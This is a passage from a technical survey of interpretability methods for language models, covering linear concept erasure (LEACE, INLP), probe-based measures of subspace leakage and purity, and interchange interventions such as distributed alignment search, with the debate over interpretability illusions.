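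If all the class means coincide, no linear predictor can achieve a lower convex loss than a constant one. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average score, which for a linear predictor is the score of the class mean. When the means coincide, this score is the same for every class, so giving it to every example does at least as well as the predictor. Conversely, if the means differ, then starting from the best constant predictor, a small change in the weights along the difference lowers the cross-entropy loss. For two classes, removing Δ therefore also solves R-LACE's game for logistic regression.

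Many linear maps equalise the means, including the one that sends everything to zero. LEACE chooses the map that changes the hidden states least, measured by mean squared distance. Let x be a hidden state with the overall mean subtracted, and let Σ be the total covariance. For two classes, the whitening matrix Σ^(−1/2) turns the mean difference into v = Σ^(−1/2)Δ. Projecting orthogonally onto v and changing back to the original coordinates gives

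Px = Σ^(1/2)(vvᵀ/(vᵀv))Σ^(−1/2)x = Δ(ΔᵀΣ⁻¹x) / (ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ).

LEACE keeps (I − P)x and adds the overall mean back. Replacing Σ with the within-class covariance Σ_W gives the same P, because Σ⁻¹Δ and Σ_W⁻¹Δ differ only by a factor that cancels.

In the example, Σ_W⁻¹Δ = (2/9, 1) and ΔᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δ = 13/9, so

Px = ((2x₁ + 9x₂)/13)(2, 1).

Applying P to Δ gives ((4 + 9)/13)(2, 1) = Δ, so (I − P)Δ = 0. Because the two class means differ by Δ, I − P maps them to the same point.

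P takes a weighted sum of each hidden state's coordinates, with weights (2, 9), and outputs a multiple of (2, 1). The vector (2, 9) is Sadeghi and Becker's filter, which gives more weight to the less noisy coordinate, and (2, 1) is their pattern, the direction along which the class means differ.

What remains is

(I − P)x = ((x₁ − 2x₂)/13)(9, −2).

This lies on the same line as the remainder after removing (2, 9) orthogonally. The orthogonal projection places each point on that line according to 9x₁ − 2x₂, which still differs between the classes. LEACE uses x₁ − 2x₂, whose average is the same in both. The three options compare as follows:

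| Method | Accuracy inside | Accuracy outside | Mean squared change when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal projection onto (2, 1) | 66% | 50% | 8.65 |
| Orthogonal projection onto (2, 9) | 73% | 62% | 1.87 |
| LEACE | 73% | 50% | 4.71 |

LEACE can do this because it is an oblique projection. To make the means equal, I − P only has to send Δ to zero, which doesn't determine where the remaining information goes. LEACE uses the scores uncorrelated with the label to reconstruct as much of the original hidden state as it can.

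An oblique projection can lengthen a vector, which an orthogonal projection never does. Here, I − P turns (0, 1) into the longer vector (−1.38, 0.31). Belrose and colleagues found that repeated erasure made hidden states grow without limit at some layers of some models, and they had to blend in an orthogonal projection to stop the growth.

### Erasure in BERT and larger models

On BERT's final-layer hidden states for short biographies, LEACE reduced gender prediction to chance by removing one dimension. R-LACE came close, but INLP did not reach chance with a comparably small edit. The gap between LEACE and INLP was larger for parts of speech. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and a classifier still did better than always guessing the most frequent class. LEACE needed to remove only 17 dimensions for 18 categories.

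Belrose and colleagues also erased part-of-speech information from every layer in turn, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. Erasing the concept at one layer changes the inputs to the next, so they fitted each eraser on hidden states that the earlier erasers had altered. In LLaMA 7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an orthogonal projection that removes the same covariance. Erasing random subspaces of the same rank left it at 0.69. With the orthogonal projection alone, they would have greatly overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

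Even with LEACE, the increase in loss probably reflects some damage beyond the removal of part-of-speech information. In three of the four Pythia models, scrubbing with LEACE raised the loss above 2.66 bits, the loss of a predictor that uses only token frequencies. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should do better.

### What equal means do not guarantee

The theorem covers only convex losses, which excludes accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank the classes correctly when their means are equal. Suppose one class always scores 0, and the other scores 1 in 80% of cases and −4 in the rest. Both average 0, yet the second class scores higher 80% of the time, and a threshold at one half classifies 90% correctly if the classes are equally frequent. A classifier built to maximise accuracy would pick up this difference, which logistic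 regression would miss.

Equal means over a whole dataset can also hide differences within parts of it. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that gender might be unpredictable across all biographies and still predictable among nurses. Something like this happened in the LEACE experiment, where Belrose and colleagues measured how much a profession classifier's success rate differed between women and men in the same profession. Erasure reduced the typical gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but retraining the classifier on the erased hidden states raised it to 0.158.

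The guarantee does not cover non-linear predictors. After 35 rounds of INLP on GloVe embeddings, an MLP still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. Researchers have also built non-linear erasers, but Belrose and colleagues note that an eraser fitted against one family of predictors tends not to protect against another.

Erasure can remove too much as well as too little. If women are more common in some professions, erasing gender shifts the average hidden states for those professions. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes a variant of LEACE, called SPLINCE, that guards against this. Like LEACE, it requires the edited hidden states to have no covariance with the concept, but it also requires their covariance with the task label to stay the same.

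### Retention, leakage, purity and interference

Probing studies have mostly tested how well a subspace predicts a concept, and erasure studies have tested what is left without the subspace. Naowarat and colleagues test both with four measures. Each uses a linear probe trained either on Ph, the part of the representation h inside the subspace, or on (I − P)h, the part outside it.

- Retention is the accuracy for the concept inside its subspace. At best it equals the accuracy on the full hidden state, and at worst that of always guessing the most frequent class.
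- Leakage is the accuracy for the concept outside the subspace. The best and worst cases are the reverse of those for retention.
- Purity is the error rate for a second concept inside the subspace. High is good, because the subspace should reveal nothing else.
- Interference is the error rate for the second concept outside the subspace. It should be no higher than on the full hidden state.

The measures are used to compare five estimators: multinomial logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe whose weight vectors span the subspace), LDA, centroid PCA, the covariance estimator and LEACE. Random subspaces serve as a baseline.

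Earlier erasure studies often estimated the subspace and trained the probe on the same examples, where LEACE is guaranteed to make the class means exactly equal. Naowarat and colleagues used three separate sets of examples to estimate the subspace, train the probe and test it. For gender and profession in BERT, these were the training, development and test biographies, respectively. For phones and speakers, they estimated the subspaces at layer 11 of HuBERT from five hours of speech, then trained the probes on 70% of each new speaker's recording and tested them on the other 30%.

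This is the leakage, in per cent:

| Concept | Most frequent class | Logistic regression | LDA | Centroid PCA | Covariance estimator | LEACE | Full hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 53.5 | 98.7 | 99.0 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.6 | 99.1 |
| Profession | 30.0 | 63.8 | 63.0 | 29.8 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 74.7 |
| Phone | 7.8 | 85.6 | 86.0 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 87.8 |
| Speaker | 2.7 | 63.0 | 63.6 | 54.3 | 54.4 | 54.4 | 79.9 |

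The logistic regression subspace predicts gender with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the full hidden state. A new probe still gets 98.7% accuracy after that subspace is removed.

LEACE's leakage matches the covariance estimator's on all four concepts, just as its retention matches LDA's. Retention matches because LEACE applies the same weights to hidden states as LDA does, so a probe inside the subspace gets the same scores. Leakage matches because removing the LEACE component sends the same directions to zero as removing the covariance estimator's, so the remainder holds the same information in different coordinates. In the two-dimensional example, LEACE likewise matches LDA's 73% inside the subspace and the mean difference's 50% outside it.

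Purity and interference follow the same rule. These are the error rates, in per cent, for the other concept in each pair:

| Subspace and measure | Best case | Logistic regression | LDA | Centroid PCA | Covariance estimator | LEACE | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, purity | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 68.3 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Gender, interference | 25.3 | 25.5 | 25.3 | 30.5 | 26.5 | 26.5 | 70.0 |
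| Profession, purity | 46.5 | 13.5 | 26.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 26.6 | 0.9 |
| Profession, interference | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 14.8 | 15.2 | 15.1 | 46.5 |
| Phone, purity | 97.3 | 93.1 | 94.6 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.3 | 20.1 |
| Phone, interference | 20.1 | 22.6 | 22.0 | 21.1 | 21.1 | 21.2 | 97.3 |
| Speaker, purity | 92.2 | 73.8 | 88.3 | 38.7 | 39.4 | 88.3 | 12.2 |
| Speaker, interference | 12.2 | 12.4 | 12.4 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 92.2 |

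Testing only the gender subspace would have missed the overlap between gender and profession. That subspace has one dimension, so it can hold little information about 28 professions, and removing it barely affects them. But gender can be predicted almost perfectly from the profession subspace that centroid PCA or the covariance estimator finds, presumably because professions differ in their share of women and so their averages differ in gender too. LDA and LEACE partly avoid gender because they treat its variation within each profession as noise. LEACE still has to remove the differences between the profession averages, which raises the gender error from 0.9% to 15.1%.

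Phones and speakers are much better separated. Removing either one lowers the other's score by at most two or three points, which is consistent with earlier work that found their centroid subspaces nearly perpendicular.

A low score on one measure can be misleading if another is bad. For example, a subspace that retains almost nothing will usually score very well on purity and interference. The scores also depend on how well the full hidden state predicts each concept, so Naowarat and colleagues advise against comparing them directly across models or tasks.

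### Leakage on new data

LEACE's guarantee of zero leakage covers only the data used to compute the class means. On new biographies, gender was still predictable with 58.6% accuracy, against 53.5% for always guessing the more frequent gender. In a version of BERT fine-tuned to predict professions, the accuracy for gender was 68.5%. Phones (speech sounds) were still predictable with 29.6% accuracy, almost four times that of always guessing the most frequent phone.

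Sampling error is one cause of leakage. Suppose hidden states have 768 coordinates and the two classes are Gaussian, equally frequent and separable with 99% accuracy. If a researcher erases a mean difference estimated from 200 examples per class, a probe trained on plenty of new data can still reach about 88% accuracy, because small estimation errors across the many coordinates add up to a usable signal. With 10,000 examples per class, the probe's accuracy falls to 58%. There were far more biographies than that, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the leakage of gender.

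For speakers, the obvious cause is that the people in the test were new. Naowarat and colleagues confirmed this by estimating the speaker subspace from the probe's own training data. Leakage then fell to chance, and retention, purity and interference were all close to their best values. They also tried LEACE with 1,172 speakers, keeping different numbers of dimensions:

| Speakers | Dimensions | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
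|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 48.9 | 54.4 | 88.3 | 12.5 |
| 1,172 | 40 | 60.9 | 39.7 | 89.0 | 12.4 |
| 1,172 | 100 | 70.2 | 23.8 | 83.9 | 12.6 |
| 1,172 | 300 | 75.6 | 11.3 | 60.5 | 14.0 |
| 1,172 | 500 | 77.4 | 6.9 | 30.2 | 17.1 |
| 1,172 | 700 | 79.0 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 36.6 |

Using more speakers helps, but using more dimensions helps more, though the added dimensions also capture information about phones. At 700 of HuBERT's 768 dimensions, the speaker subspace holds almost all the information about both speakers and phones, so it barely separates the two. No row is clearly the right choice. A researcher who wants a compact description of speakers might stop at 100 dimensions, while one who wants to anonymise recordings might accept 500, since phones can still be identified fairly well from the other 268.

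Gender and phone have fixed lists of values, so a researcher can sample every class. For voices, faces or the world's languages, any estimate has to extend to classes nobody has labelled.

### Several subspaces for one concept

The logistic regression subspace for gender leaks so much that other directions must predict gender about as well. Naowarat and colleagues take this as evidence that hidden states contain redundant information. Studies have measured the angles between concept subspaces or how classes are arranged inside them, usually with estimators chosen for retention. Because another subspace with the same retention might have a different geometry, Naowarat and colleagues would draw conclusions about structure only where retention is high and leakage is low.

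Fine-tuning can make the problem extreme. In the BERT model fine-tuned to predict professions, random subspaces predicted profession with 84.1% accuracy, the same as the full hidden state. High retention in that model is therefore not evidence that a subspace was well chosen.

Leakage can also occur without a second copy of the concept. In the earlier example with two correlated coordinates, the concept shifted only the first, and LDA gave the direction (1, −0.8), which cancels their shared noise. Removing that direction orthogonally still leaves 59% accuracy, because part of the concept's shift is perpendicular to it.

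Low leakage doesn't rule out a network storing several copies of a concept. If a network stored gender in ten separate groups of coordinates, the difference between the two class means, Δ, would still be a single vector with components in all ten groups, and LEACE would erase every copy by removing one dimension. For a two-valued concept, if a rank-1 projection has no leakage under a convex loss, the direction it removes must be Δ. Retention, by contrast, constrains the weights used to read the concept, and many sets of weights can work almost equally well.

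### Measuring information with the model's own predictions

Guerner and colleagues define four similar measures without a probe. They use the probabilities that a language model assigns to the next word to calculate mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. Encapsulation corresponds to retention and erasure to low leakage. Containment asks how little the subspace reveals about the next word beyond the concept, and stability asks how much of that other information survives outside. The last two correspond to purity and low interference, except that they cover everything else about the next word instead of one other labelled concept. (Naowarat and colleagues use "containment" for retention and leakage together.)

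Guerner and colleagues differ mainly in how they treat correlated features. In their imaginary corpus of "walk" and "go", the verb alone reveals the number, so an ordinary probe would detect number outside the subspace even if the subspace were exactly right. They avoid this by breaking the correlation. They take the part of one hidden state that lies outside the subspace, combine it with the inside parts of hidden states from other contexts, and average the model's predictions. The verb's identity no longer comes with a matching number, so information about number remains only if the outside part itself affects which form the model predicts.

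They applied these measures to the one-dimensional subspaces that LEACE finds. The scores are ratios to the information in the full hidden state, and higher is better:

| Concept and model | Erasure | Encapsulation | Containment | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number, GPT-2 large | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Verb number, Llama 2 7B | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 1.05 |
| Grammatical gender, French GPT-2 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
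| Average, including restaurant-review sentiment | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

Without the recombination, erasure for number in GPT-2 large would have been 0.69 instead of 0.78, so correlated features account for some of the apparent leakage.

In the same model, the subspace carries 52% of the information about number and the rest of the hidden state carries 22%, while about a quarter is in neither part alone. Guerner and colleagues could not tell whether correlations had distorted LEACE's result or the model encodes number partly non-linearly. The model would also never produce the recombined hidden states itself, and its predictions from them may be less reliable.

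These measures reflect how the model uses a subspace more closely than a probe does, but they require a model that predicts words and a concept that shows in the next word. Probes also work on BERT and HuBERT. RAVEL, a benchmark for language models, instead uses interventions to test the separation of concepts. Guerner and colleagues also intervened, replacing the part of the representation inside the subspace with the corresponding part from a context with the chosen grammatical number. GPT-2 large and Llama 2 then preferred the verb form with that number almost as reliably as they had originally preferred the correct form, even though the subspace carried only about half the information.

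## Learning the projection from the model's own behaviour

With probes and erasers, researchers choose a subspace by how well the hidden states inside it predict a label. They can instead choose it by how the model's output changes when they change the contents of the subspace. A subspace that has no effect on the output then scores zero, no matter how accurately a probe can read the concept from it.

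### Exchanging part of a hidden state

An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, uses two inputs. The model first processes a source input, and the researcher saves its hidden state at one site. The model then processes a base input, but at the same site the researcher replaces some or all of the hidden state with the saved values. The later layers run as usual. Replacing only the part inside a k-dimensional subspace gives

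h′ = h_base + RRᵀ(h_source − h_base),

where R has k orthonormal columns, so that RRᵀ is an orthogonal projection.

Suppose the base is "Last year, the author" and the source is "These days, the senators". The model continues the first with "was" and the second with "are". If the subspace holds only grammatical number, exchanging it should make the model continue the base with "were", which has the source's number and the base's tense. This pair also distinguishes between failures, since the model continues with "was" if the exchange has no effect and "are" if it also transfers the source's tense.

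### One training step

Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). DAS learns R by gradient descent while the model itself stays frozen. With one column and a random starting direction, a training step on the two sentences could go as follows:

1. The model processes both sentences, and the researcher records h_base and h_source at the last token after layer 12.
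2. The formula gives h′, and the layers from 13 onwards process h′ in place of h_base.
3. The model gives "were" a probability of 0.02, because exchanging one random direction among thousands changes very little. The loss is −log 0.02, or about 3.9.
4. Backpropagation computes how the loss depends on R, and R moves a small step in the direction that lowers it. Its columns stay orthonormal.

Training repeats this over many pairs, including pairs with the same number, where the verb should not change. If δ = h_source − h_base and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to h′, the gradient with respect to R is

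(gδᵀ + δgᵀ)R.

A linear probe's gradient moves the columns of its projection only by multiples of the hidden states. DAS moves its columns towards both the difference between the inputs (δ) and the change in the hidden state that would most raise the probability of the expected word (−g).

The expected outputs come from a small algorithm with named variables, which represents a hypothesis about how the model solves the task. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of exchanges after which the model's output matches the algorithm's. The accuracy expected by chance depends on the task, and a model that often fails the task will usually score lower.

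### Relations and the words they relate

Earlier interchange interventions replaced individual neurons, which are single coordinates of a hidden layer. Geiger and colleagues show how this can fail, using the example of a network that checks whether two inputs are both 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers yes if the units add up to more than 1.8. The inputs (0, 1) give the hidden state (−0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28). Replacing the first unit's value for (0, 1) with its value for (1, 1) gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to only 1.54, so the answer stays no. It would have changed to yes if the first unit held the first input. Undoing the rotation, exchanging the first coordinate and rotating again gives the right answer.

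Their first experiment used a three-layer network that compares two pairs of objects. The answer is yes if both pairs match, as in (A, A, B, B), or neither does, as in (A, B, C, D). The hypothesis was that the network checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. In the first hidden layer, DAS found subspaces for these two variables with up to 100% accuracy, while the best groups of individual neurons in a brute-force search reached 60%. These scores are the best of three runs, measured on the training data.

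The second experiment used a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by one word, such as "car" in place of "taxi". The proposed algorithm checks whether the first word implies the second and reverses the result if the sentence contains a negation. DAS again reached 100%, using 256 dimensions for each variable.

A perfect score meant different things in the two networks. Geiger and colleagues trained a second rotation inside each subspace to test whether the subspace held the relation or only the things being compared. In BERT, they could exchange the identity of a single word within the "implies" subspace with 97 to 98% accuracy, so the subspace held the two words, and later layers could still compute the relation between them. In the equality network, the same test gave about 51%, roughly chance, so that subspace did hold the relation.

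### Letting training set the size

The researcher has to choose k before running DAS, and trying every value from 1 to 4,096 would be impractical. Boundless DAS, which Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) present in *Interpretability at Scale*, learns the size together with the directions. It rotates the whole hidden state with a square orthogonal matrix, then gives each rotated coordinate i a weight

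m_i = σ((i − a)/β) · σ((b − i)/β),

where σ is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1, and a and b are the learned boundaries of the subspace. The new coordinate is (1 − m_i) times its base value plus m_i times its source value. Because the weights are fractions, the loss has a derivative with respect to the boundaries, which a whole number of dimensions would not allow.

The temperature β falls during training, making the boundaries sharper. Suppose b = 3.5 and a is much smaller. At β = 1, coordinates 3 and 4 get weights of 0.62 and 0.38. At β = 0.1, the weights are 0.993 and 0.007. For the final test, the method rounds them to 1 and 0.

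Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model that follows instructions. The prompt told the model to say yes only if an item cost between two given prices, and it was correct 85% of the time. Of four proposed algorithms, the two that check the price against the limits fitted best. Checking only the lower limit scored 90%, and checking both limits scored 86%, compared with about 50% for random rotations. The algorithm based on the midpoint of the range scored 70%, and the one that treats the range as a single unit scored 72%, against a baseline of about 60%.

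The learned subspaces also worked in new settings. The lower-limit subspace scored 94% on the range it was trained on, $5.49 to $8.49, and 95% on a new range, $2.51 to $5.51. Adding irrelevant text to the prompt, or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no", lowered the score for the two-limit algorithm only to 83%.

Each variable took up 5 to 10% of the hidden state, or roughly 200 to 400 dimensions. This is a lot for a variable with two values, for which LDA would give a single direction. The result shows that this many dimensions are enough to control the answer, but a search with a smaller fixed k might show that far fewer are needed.

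### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

Exchanging a subspace between two inputs may change other answers as well as the intended one. The RAVEL benchmark (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests for both effects. For example, exchanging the continent subspace between Paris and Tokyo should make the model complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia", but it should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". RAVEL tests the model's output, whereas purity and interference, the earlier measures of overlap between concepts, test what a probe can predict.

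The benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. It includes 3,552 cities, each with a country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. The source can be a question about another city or a Wikipedia sentence that mentions that city. One test holds out entities and the other holds out prompt wordings.

The Cause score measures how often an exchange changes the target attribute to the source's value, and the Iso score measures how often the other attributes stay the same. The Disentangle score is their average. Ordinary DAS trains only for Cause. Multi-task DAS adds a loss for each of the other attributes, so R is also trained to keep the model's answers about them unchanged.

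Huang and colleagues tested several methods on Llama 2 7B, using the residual stream at the entity's last token. These are the Disentangle scores, in per cent:

| Method | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole hidden state | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Linear adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Mask over neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
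| Multi-task mask over neurons | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The sparse autoencoder represents each hidden state with a few of its 16,384 features. The adversarial probe follows R-LACE. The masks are trained on exchanges, as in DAS, but they select individual neurons rather than directions.

An exchange that has no effect would score about 50, since it would never change the target but would always preserve the other attributes. PCA and the sparse autoencoder scored below this baseline, and even multi-task DAS was far from fully separating the attributes. The scores are also slightly inflated because each is the best test score across all layers.

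Some attributes were harder to separate than others. With ordinary DAS, exchanging the continent subspace also changed the time zone 62% of the time, though multi-task training largely prevented such side effects. No method could separate country from language or latitude from longitude. The model may infer the language from the country, in which case exchanging any country subspace would also change the language. RAVEL's results are from 2024 and cover a single model. MIB, a later benchmark, includes the same task in a wider comparison.

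### Knowledge from memory and from the prompt

If a prompt claims that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, a model can answer from the prompt or from what it learned in training. Minder and colleagues found a single direction that controls this choice. Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, argue that one direction is not enough when the two sources agree or complement each other. On a single line, moving towards one source means moving away from the other, so no position can represent strong reliance on both.

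Their method learns two perpendicular directions, u_m for memory and u_p for the prompt. The model sees each question with three instructions: use only the prompt, use only memory, or use both. Starting from the hidden state h of the "both" version, the researchers exchange one component at a time:

h′ = h + u_m u_mᵀ(h_memory − h) should give the answer from memory,

h′ = h + u_p u_pᵀ(h_prompt − h) should give the answer from the prompt.

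The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B with four sets of questions. With one direction, the coordinates overlapped and were centred near zero whether the prompt and the model's memory conflicted, agreed or complemented each other. With two directions, the hidden states lay more along the prompt direction when the sources conflicted and more along the memory direction when they agreed. Setting the two coordinates by hand, without any instruction about which source to use, gave the same answer as the explicit instruction in 83 to 96% of cases.

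Islam and colleagues then used the directions to follow the balance word by word as a model explained its answer. The memory share at each word is

|u_mᵀh| / (|u_mᵀh| + |u_pᵀh|).

In most explanations, Llama's prompt share was larger at first, and its memory share was slightly larger later. The absolute size of these shares is hard to interpret because it depends on how large the hidden states' components along the two directions usually are, and because a coordinate of −2 counts the same as one of 2. Comparing the shares between two kinds of text is safer than reading 0.5 as an equal balance.

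One such comparison was between responses with and without hallucinations, meaning claims that the supplied documents do not support. The average memory share was only slightly higher with hallucinations (0.54) than without (0.51). Lowering the memory coordinate and raising the prompt coordinate during generation reduced the number of hallucinated responses from 243 to 193 out of 450, as judged by a larger Llama model. Fisher's exact test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.001, so the drop is unlikely to be chance. Raising the prompt coordinate alone reduced the number to 221. The paper gives a p-value of 0.048 for this, but the same test on the published counts gives about 0.16. An earlier method by Sun and colleagues prevented 73 hallucinations, compared with 50 for this one, so the two directions are probably not the only cause.

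### An exchange can create the effect it measures

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) object that an exchange can change the output through a direction that normally does not affect the model's answer. Suppose hidden states have two coordinates, the source and base states differ by (2, 0), and the output equals the second coordinate. The first coordinate is disconnected, because it differs between the inputs but does not affect the output. The second is dormant, because changing it would change the output but it is the same for both inputs.

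| What the researcher exchanges | Change in the hidden state | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates | (2, 0) | 0 |
| The first coordinate | (2, 0) | 0 |
| The second coordinate | (0, 0) | 0 |
| The direction (1, 1)/√2 | (1, 1) | 1 |

The last exchange works because the same vector sets both the size and the direction of the move. The difference (2, 0) has a component of √2 along (1, 1)/√2, and moving by √2 in that direction adds 1 to each coordinate. The difference comes from the first coordinate and reaches the output through the second.

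DAS will find this direction if training rewards a larger output. For a unit vector (cos t, sin t), the exchange changes the output by 2 cos t sin t, or sin 2t, which is greatest at 45 degrees. The gradient above pulls R towards both the difference between the inputs and the direction that affects the output. When these are perpendicular, the direction halfway between them changes the output most.

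Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence about Mary and John going to a store that ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model continues with "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write to the residual stream whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this to copy the other name. The feed-forward part of layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes little.

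They ran DAS with one direction in the hidden units of this feed-forward part and, for comparison, in the residual stream after layer 8. The feed-forward part has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 output coordinates, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected. In the residual stream, every direction can affect at least one later layer, so they counted a direction as disconnected if it did not affect where the three main name-copying heads attend. The table gives the average reduction in the log-odds of the right name over the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means that the log-odds favour the wrong name on average.

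| Exchange | Feed-forward part | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at the site | −8% | 124% |
| DAS direction | 47% | 141% |
| DAS direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 14% |

The feed-forward column closely resembles the two-coordinate example. Neither the whole site nor the disconnected part reduces the preference, but the combined direction nearly halves it. In the residual stream, removing the disconnected part makes little difference. The direction found there has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the copying heads' attention between the names, so it is close to one that later layers use.

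The same problem appeared with facts. In GPT-2 XL, exchanging a single feed-forward direction could change the answer for the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, but the effect disappeared without the disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues connect this to ROME, a method that edits a fact by adding a rank-1 matrix to one layer's weights. Such an edit can work in layers that do not store the fact, because it can activate a dormant direction, so a successful edit is weak evidence of where the model stores the fact.

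They expect the problem in almost any feed-forward layer that lies between two components when one passes information to the other through the residual stream. The layer's hidden units will usually correlate with that information, and changing them along some direction can usually have the same effect as changing the information itself. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the feed-forward weights with random ones.

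### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who invented DAS, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They accept the algebra but reject the word "illusion". They argue that hidden states naturally vary in directions that the next layer ignores, so a good direction will often have a disconnected part too.

The reply's main example is a small network from the original paper. For an input x, it computes three hidden units, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second unit plus the third. Makelov and colleagues accept the third unit as the true carrier of x and call (1, 1, 0)/√2 illusory. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, exchanging either direction changes the output from 1 to 5. The reply then removes the disconnected part of the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). With this vector, the exchange formula gives an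 output of only 1.8, so the test appears to reject the true carrier.

But (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of 0.45, and the formula performs an exchange along a direction only if the vector has length one. After rescaling, the exchange adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) to the hidden state and the output is 5, the full effect. Wu and colleagues incorrectly state in a footnote that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger. Still, the example exposes a weakness in the test. Removing the disconnected part of (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves the same direction, so the illusory direction also passes. The output depends on only one direction here, and the test reduces every candidate to it.

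In this toy network, exchanging the whole hidden layer also changes the output to 5, so the layer carries the signal and the only question is which direction in it is responsible. In GPT-2's feed-forward part, exchanging everything did not help at all, so the comparison with a full exchange is the more convincing evidence there.

In their reply, Wu and colleagues also point out that the feed-forward direction made the model choose the wrong name in at most 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 solves the task 91.6% of the time. They see this as a failure to find any structure, since DAS often reaches much higher accuracy elsewhere. Makelov and colleagues had argued that accuracy is too strict a measure when several components share a task, because shifting the log-odds by half is a large effect even if the answer stays the same. Even replacing the entire residual stream at the last token changed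 the answer in only 55% of cases. The experiment on facts is harder to dismiss for low accuracy, because the exchange did change answers there.

Researchers still disagree about how to describe a site whose directions cancel each other. In the two-coordinate example, exchanging (1, 1)/√2 raises the output by 1 and exchanging (1, −1)/√2 lowers it by 1. One description is that the site plays no part, and another is that it carries the concept twice with opposite effects. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that both fit the algebra but think exact cancellation is unlikely to be a real mechanism in so many layers.

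Their case is stronger on the narrower question of localisation. If DAS succeeds with random feed-forward weights, its success with trained weights cannot show that training put the concept there. The objection is weaker for the residual stream, because every component at that position reads from it and adds to it. DAS could still combine a direction that has almost no effect on later layers with one along which activations hardly vary between inputs. A researcher can check for this by comparing the result with that of a full exchange and by measuring whether the inputs differ along the directions that later layers read.

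### Why the map has to be simple

DAS rotates the hidden state before exchanging coordinates, but Geiger and colleagues noted that any invertible and differentiable map would work for an interchange intervention. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly general assumptions, a sufficiently flexible non-linear map can align any network with any algorithm. In one experiment, non-linear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on randomly initialised language models that could not do the task with Mary and John.

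In a simplified version of the argument, an invertible map φ turns each hidden state into two parts, one to exchange and one to keep. Suppose φ gives input A the parts (1, 1) and input B the parts (2, 2). Exchanging the first part from B into A gives (2, 1), which no real input produces. The data don't determine which hidden state φ⁻¹ should return for (2, 1), so it can return any unused hidden state that leads to the desired output. A flexible enough map can do this for every pair of inputs, and the researcher then attributes to the network a result that the map produced.

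A linear map has no such freedom. Once R is fixed, the formula for h′ determines the result of every exchange, including for pairs that R was not trained on. Low rank restricts the map further, since it takes only 4,095 numbers to specify one direction in 4,096 dimensions, compared with about 779,000 for a 200-dimensional subspace.

Linearity is not a complete safeguard, however. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks that solved the equality task only at chance. DAS could not raise the accuracy of exchanges above chance when the hidden layer was small, but it could when the layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input. Wu and colleagues, who introduced Boundless DAS, obtained accuracy of up to 69% on an untrained 7-billion-parameter model, about the same as always giving the most frequent answer. The score fell to zero in the new settings where Alpaca had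 done well, and also on a second untrained model. Testing on new inputs and repeating the search on an untrained network are therefore worthwhile even for linear maps.

The restriction also means that a linear search can miss a concept the network stores non-linearly, as in the small recurrent networks that kept symbols in onion-like layers. The intervention that worked there was non-linear, but it followed from a specific hypothesis about how the networks stored the sequence. Sutter and colleagues' result is much less of a problem for a map whose form the researcher fixes in advance than for maps that can take almost any form.

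## Searching layers, token positions and components for a concept

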